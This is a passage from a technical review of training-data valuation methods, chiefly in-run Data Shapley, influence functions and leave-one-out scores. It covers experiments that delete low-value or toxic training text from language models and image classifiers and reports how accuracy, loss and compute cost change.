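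An example's usefulness also changes as the training set shrinks. Brajovic and colleagues ranked training examples with a score related to memorisation, based on predictions by models that had not trained on the example. When they deleted the highest-scored examples first, accuracy rose initially and then collapsed. Deleting those examples last gave nearly the best accuracy when little data remained.

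Methods that keep unusual examples can keep errors too. *When Does Data Value Reduce to Class Balance?* tests this by corrupting 30% of a CIFAR-100 dataset with randomly labeled outliers, then selecting 100 images. Greedy coverage selected 97% corrupted images and reached 1.1% accuracy, which is chance level, while random selection reached 15.6%. Selecting the most typical images avoided the corrupted ones but covered too little of the data, and reached 22.6%. Discarding the less typical half of the data and then applying greedy coverage worked best, reaching 38.7%. That filter probably also discards unusual but correct images. It still improved accuracy with 30% of the data corrupted, but in a cleaner dataset, losing those images could reduce accuracy more than keeping the errors would.

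## Does removal help large neural networks?

Deleting low-scoring text has helped small language models learn faster, but there is much less evidence that it makes the final model more accurate. Most of this research concerns pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next word in a large collection of text.

Computing either score by retraining is infeasible for large neural networks. In *Data Shapley in One Training Run*, Wang, Mittal and colleagues (2024) trained GPT2-small, a language model with 124 million parameters, which takes about four days on one graphics processor. In one test they ranked about 320,000 pieces of training text. Exact leave-one-out (LOO) scores for all of them would take about 3,500 years on the same processor. A single random order for Shapley values would take roughly half as long without truncation, and an estimate needs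 many orders. Larger models take even longer to retrain, up to months for a single run according to Lin and colleagues. Seed noise would also be larger than most of the scores.

Researchers therefore estimate LOO scores with influence functions, and Shapley values with methods that need one training run or a few small ones.

### A Shapley value for each training step

In-run Data Shapley, the method that Wang and colleagues introduced, treats each step of stochastic gradient descent (SGD) as a separate game. The players are the examples in that step's batch B. Let w be the parameters before the step, η the learning rate, g(z) the gradient of the loss on training example z, and G(S) the sum of these gradients over a subset S of the batch. If only the examples in S contributed to the update, the parameters would become w − ηG(S). The utility of S is the resulting fall in the validation loss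 L:

U(S) = L(w) − L(w − ηG(S))

A single step changes the parameters very little, so a short expansion approximates this well:

U(S) ≈ η g(val)·G(S) − (η²/2) G(S)ᵀ H G(S)

Here g(val) is the gradient of the validation loss and H is its Hessian. The first-order version keeps only the first term, which is a sum with one part per example. Each example then adds the same amount to every subset, and that amount is its Shapley value for the step:

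φ(z) ≈ η g(val)·g(z)

The value is positive when a step that lowers the loss on z also lowers the validation loss. The second-order version keeps the squared term, which contains a product for every pair of examples. The Shapley value splits each product equally between the two examples, which gives

φ(z) ≈ η g(val)·g(z) − (η²/2) g(z)ᵀ H G(B)

The extra term usually lowers the value of an example that has near-copies in the same batch. Wang and colleagues define utility as the change in loss, so they print both formulas with the opposite sign from those above, but they also treat negative values as harmful.

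Shapley values are additive across utility functions, so an example's score for the whole run is the sum of its values over the training steps whose batches included it.

In this setting, LOO scores and Shapley values are nearly equal. To first order they are identical, because an example's contribution doesn't depend on the rest of the batch. To second order, the LOO score subtracts the whole interaction between an example and the rest of the batch, while the Shapley value subtracts half of it. The two can differ substantially when the learning rate is high. Suppose a model has one parameter, w = 1, and a validation loss of w²/2, and the batch holds two copies of an example whose gradient is 1. At a learning rate of 0.8, one copy alone would cut the loss from 0.50 to 0.02, but both together overshoot the minimum and cut it only to 0.18. Each copy has a Shapley value of +0.16, a LOO score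 of −0.16 and a first-order value of +0.80. Learning rates in real training are far smaller, so the second-order term matters much less. For GPT2, Wang and colleagues found that the first-order formula was generally within 10% of the actual change in loss, and the second-order one within 4%.

The larger difference from both original scores is that the method starts every step from the parameters that the full training run reached. It therefore ignores how leaving out an example at one step would have changed the later steps, an effect that Hara and colleagues' backward pass tracks. It also measures redundancy directly only between examples in the same batch. Redundancy with earlier batches can still affect the scores indirectly, because text that the model has already learned tends to produce smaller gradients.

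The first-order scores add almost no time to training. In a linear layer, the gradient for one example is the outer product of the layer's input a and an error signal b, so the inner product of two examples' gradients is (a₁·a₂)(b₁·b₂). Training already computes a and b for every example in a batch, so the algorithm adds the validation examples to each batch and calculates the inner products from the stored values. Second-order scores roughly double the training time. The developer needs the validation data before training starts, a limitation that *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (2024) also stresses.

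### Deleting the negatively scored text

Wang and colleagues trained GPT2-small on about 10 billion tokens (words or parts of words) from the Pile, a public text collection, and scored the text on the Pile's validation set. Although the Pile's makers had already filtered it, about 16% of the pieces had negative second-order scores. Some of these were low-quality, and others may have come from domains unlike the validation text. The researchers then deleted every negatively scored piece and retrained. With either version of the score, the model reached a test loss of 3.75 in about 25% fewer steps than in the original run.

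Removing text that was merely useless would have reduced training steps by about 16%, assuming pieces of similar length. The actual reduction was larger, which suggests that some of the deleted text slowed learning. Random deletion would probably not have reduced the steps, since a random 84% of the text looks much like the whole. A quality classifier is a stronger alternative because it takes little compute and might remove much of the same text, but the experiment did not compare the two methods.

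Wang and colleagues also used influence functions to choose which text to delete. This sped up training slightly less than deleting text by in-run Shapley scores did. The experiment is the closest there is to a comparison of LOO and Shapley scores on pretraining text, but it is indirect. The influence functions used only the final model, while the in-run scores used the whole training run, and that difference alone could explain the result.

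The saving also excludes the computation used for scoring. One full run to compute first-order scores, followed by a cleaned run with 25% fewer steps, takes 1.75 times the computation of the original run. Cleaning therefore saves computation only if the developer trains more than four models on the cleaned text.

Faster learning gives a better final model when the developer has more text than there is computing time to train on, because the steps saved can be used on other text. When text is scarce, it can lead to a worse one. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments in which models of up to 7 to 9 billion parameters trained on a limited pool of web text several times over. Filtered text gave better results at first, but unfiltered text overtook it once the models had repeated the filtered pool too often.

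### Choosing text for a one-billion-parameter model

Min, Chen and Li (2026) compared data selection rules on a larger model in *GRASP*. Each rule chose the same amount of text from a pool of 10 billion tokens. The training description lists two million sequences of 2,048 tokens, about 4 billion in total, so the rules probably discarded more than half of the pool. They then trained a one-billion-parameter model on each selection for 25 billion tokens. The table gives each model's loss on held-out web text and its accuracy on SciQ, a set of multiple-choice science questions.

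| Selection rule | Held-out loss | SciQ accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.964 | 32.0% |
| In-run Shapley, first order | 2.963 | 30.9% |
| In-run Shapley, second order | 2.955 | 30.5% |
| GRASP | 2.942 | 34.0% |

In-run Shapley values did only slightly better than random choice on loss and worse on the science questions. The test may understate how well the method works, because Min and colleagues computed the scores by replaying training on 50,000 sequences with 256 validation examples, not during a full run. GRASP had the best results, but it beat random choice by only 0.022 in loss, or about 2% in perplexity (a measure of how uncertain the model is about the next token).

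GRASP's lead looked much larger early in training. After 14,000 steps, the training loss was 2.46 with GRASP's text and 2.62 with random text. But each model's training loss was measured on its own selected text, so a rule that selects predictable text will lower that loss even if the model learns nothing extra.

GRASP scores a whole subset of training examples. It sums each example's estimated relevance to the target task, then adjusts the total for how strongly the examples push the parameters in the same direction. Min and colleagues tested its predictions by retraining a model with 50 million parameters on many random subsets. With 80% of the text kept, the rank correlation between predicted and actual performance on SciQ was 0.49 for the full method and 0.17 for the sum of relevance scores alone. With 99% kept, both were 0.21. Accounting for interactions between examples therefore improved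 the predictions a great deal with 80% kept but made little difference with 99% kept, where both methods predicted poorly.

*DATE-LM* (2025), a benchmark for methods that trace a model's behaviour to its training data, adds other baselines, including a classifier that rates how educational a document is. A "temperature" setting controls how closely the selection follows the scores by adding randomness. Every selection method was sensitive to this setting, and at very high or low temperatures the tracing methods could do worse than random selection.

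Matlin and colleagues argue that tracing methods should guide pretraining, but they consider it unsettled whether these methods beat filters that need less computation. They propose comparing the two at equal total computation, including the computation used for scoring, and say their position fails if the tracing methods do not win. One of the filters is perplexity, which is calculated from the loss, so the test would include the language-model version of the loss filter that did well on noisy image labels.

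### Deleting text to make a model less toxic

Developers can also remove text that harms something other than accuracy. *IF-GUIDE* (2025) used influence functions to find the documents that most increased toxic output from Pythia-160M, a 160-million-parameter language model trained on a billion tokens of web text. Deleting up to 10% of the documents and retraining from scratch cut toxicity by at most 10%. Matlin and colleagues report that deleting 50% cut it by a third, but worsened the model's perplexity by 21% and its score on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, by 13%.

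Deleting whole documents removed a lot of useful text, because common words and isolated odd tokens in harmless text had raised many of the scores. Instead, penalising about 2% of the tokens during training cut toxicity by a factor of 4 to 10 while keeping the model about as fluent.

### Fine-tuning data

Fine-tuning continues the training of a pretrained model on a smaller dataset for a particular task. One bad example has more weight in fine-tuning than in pretraining, and retraining takes little enough compute to test several deletions.

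Most language models are trained with Adam, an optimiser that scales each parameter's step using its recent gradients, but Wang and colleagues derived their scores for SGD. *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the gradient g(z) in the first-order formula with an approximation of the update that Adam would make from it. The resulting scores had a correlation of 0.999 with the actual effects of single Adam steps, compared with 0.84 for the SGD formula. Training ran at 95% of its normal speed while the scores were being computed.

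They then fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small language model, on 5,000 film-review sentences. They deleted the lowest-scoring, highest-scoring or random sentences and retrained with three random seeds. The table gives accuracy on 872 validation sentences. AdamW is a common version of Adam.

| Deleted | AdamW, lowest scores | AdamW, random | AdamW, highest scores | SGD, lowest scores | SGD, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
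| 10% | 88.8% | 87.0% | 85.6% | 83.9% | 81.3% |
| 20% | 87.2% | 86.8% | 86.1% | 82.3% | 77.1% |
| 30% | 86.8% | 86.0% | 85.0% | 71.2% | 67.6% |

With AdamW, deleting the lowest-scored training sentences led to more correct classifications on the 872 evaluation sentences than deleting sentences at random. The difference was 15 sentences when 10% of the training data was deleted, three at 20% and seven at 30%. The scores clearly contain some information, but the comparison doesn't include a model trained on all 5,000 sentences, so it doesn't establish that deletion raised accuracy. If the scores were also computed from the 872 evaluation sentences, the measured gains are too high.

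Ding and colleagues also estimated Shapley values by retraining, once with SGD and once with Adam, and found a correlation of only 0.06 between the two sets. They conclude that an example's value depends on the optimiser. That is plausible, but noise could produce a similarly low correlation. Wang and Jia's Shapley values for CIFAR-10 had a rank correlation of only 0.04 when only the seed changed. Comparing two separate estimates with Adam would show how much of the disagreement is noise.

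In *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning*, Fein and Aranguiz-Dias (2025) tested removal on a reward model, which learns to predict which of two texts people prefer. Deleting 10% of the training examples by influence score and retraining raised accuracy by 1.5%. Gradient similarity, a simpler score, was better than influence scores at finding helpful examples but not harmful ones.

Min and colleagues come closest to comparing the two families of scores on a fine-tuned network. They used ResNet-18, an image classifier pretrained on ImageNet, and 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, 10% of them mislabeled.

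| Score | Detecting wrong labels (AUC) | Accuracy, 80% kept | Accuracy, 20% kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.54 | 74.5% | 50.9% |
| Influence functions | 0.76 | 76.9% | 45.8% |
| In-run Shapley, first order | 0.80 | 75.5% | 55.6% |
| In-run Shapley, second order | 0.80 | 75.9% | 52.8% |

In-run Shapley values were better at finding wrong labels and at picking a very small training set. Influence functions gave the most accurate model when the fewest examples were removed, which is the case closest to cleansing, but their one-point lead could easily be chance. Both methods are approximations, so these results do not show how exact LOO and Shapley scores would compare.

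### Learned and structured Shapley values

Another way to avoid repeated retraining is to train a second network that predicts Shapley values. Sun, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Fast-DataShapley*, use the fact that the Shapley values of n examples are the numbers φᵢ that minimise

Σ P(S) × [V(S) − V(none) − Σ φᵢ]²

The outer sum runs over all subsets S except the empty and full ones, and the inner sum runs over the examples in S. All n values must add up to V(D) − V(none). The weight P(S) is proportional to 1 / [C(n, |S|) × |S| × (n − |S|)]. Training minimises this error on sampled subsets, so it doesn't require calculating true Shapley values first. Once trained, the predictor takes a new test image and returns a value for every training example.

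Sun and colleagues used only 100 training images from MNIST or CIFAR-10, because the computation needed to train their predictor grows exponentially with that number. For each test image, they deleted the training images with the highest values. After a 10% deletion on CIFAR-10, the loss was 4.52 with their predictor, 1.14 with Data Shapley and 1.06 with LOO. The comparison favours the predictor because it scores the training images separately for each test image, while Data Shapley and LOO used one ranking for the whole test set. With ten classes and 100 images, deleting the best ten for one test image can remove almost every picture of its class. The experiment measures how much training images contribute to a prediction and does not test whether removing harmful images improves accuracy.

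In *From Points to Coalitions*, Xiao, Dou and colleagues handle far more data by grouping similar examples into clusters, with smaller clusters inside them. They estimate Shapley values for the clusters and divide each cluster's value among its members. Their utility function also gives higher scores to subsets whose differently labelled examples lie far apart, so the resulting values do not reflect accuracy alone.

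In tests on four datasets, models were trained on only the top-ranked 30% of the examples. On Fashion-MNIST, which has 70,000 images, accuracy was 89.1%, compared with 87.9% using Monte Carlo Shapley values and 81.1% using random choice. On 45 million records of advertising clicks, the AUC was 0.627, compared with 0.618 for Monte Carlo Shapley and 0.602 for random choice, and scoring took 12 hours instead of the 48 needed for Monte Carlo Shapley. The tests removed 70% of the data and included no model trained on all of it, so it is open whether deleting only the lowest-scored few per cent would help.

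### From small models to large ones

A developer can avoid most of the computation needed for scoring by using a small model, if its scores also suit the large one. Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025), in *Small-to-Large Generalization*, trained language models of several sizes on ten training sets, six from single sources such as Wikipedia and four from selection methods. They checked whether the sets that gave a small model a low loss also gave a low loss to a model with 760 million parameters. Results from models with 57 million parameters, which needed 175 times less computation, closely matched those from the large one. Results from models with 40 million parameters matched on four of the six tests but matched poorly on the two question-answering tests, SQuAD and TriviaQA.

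Deleting a few examples changes a training set far less than replacing it with one from a different source, so scores for individual examples may transfer less well between networks than comparisons of whole training sets. Khaddaj and colleagues tested how well individual scores transfer between image classifiers. Scores from networks up to 1,000 times smaller predicted the largest ImageNet model's behaviour almost as well as its own scores did, with rank correlations of 0.19 and 0.21 respectively. Both correlations are weak.

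They also used small language models as proxies to select pretraining text for the 760-million-parameter model. The selected text worked better than random text with every proxy they tried, down to 125 million parameters, but the gain began to shrink when the proxy used a quarter as much computation. That corresponds to a model about half as large, because the number of training tokens grew in proportion to model size in these experiments.

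Transfer has worked across a wider gap in model size for toxicity. Matlin and colleagues report that the tokens *IF-GUIDE* chose with a 160-million-parameter model also reduced toxicity in models with up to a billion parameters. However, those models trained on the same text, so the result does not show that a rule learned from one collection would work on another.
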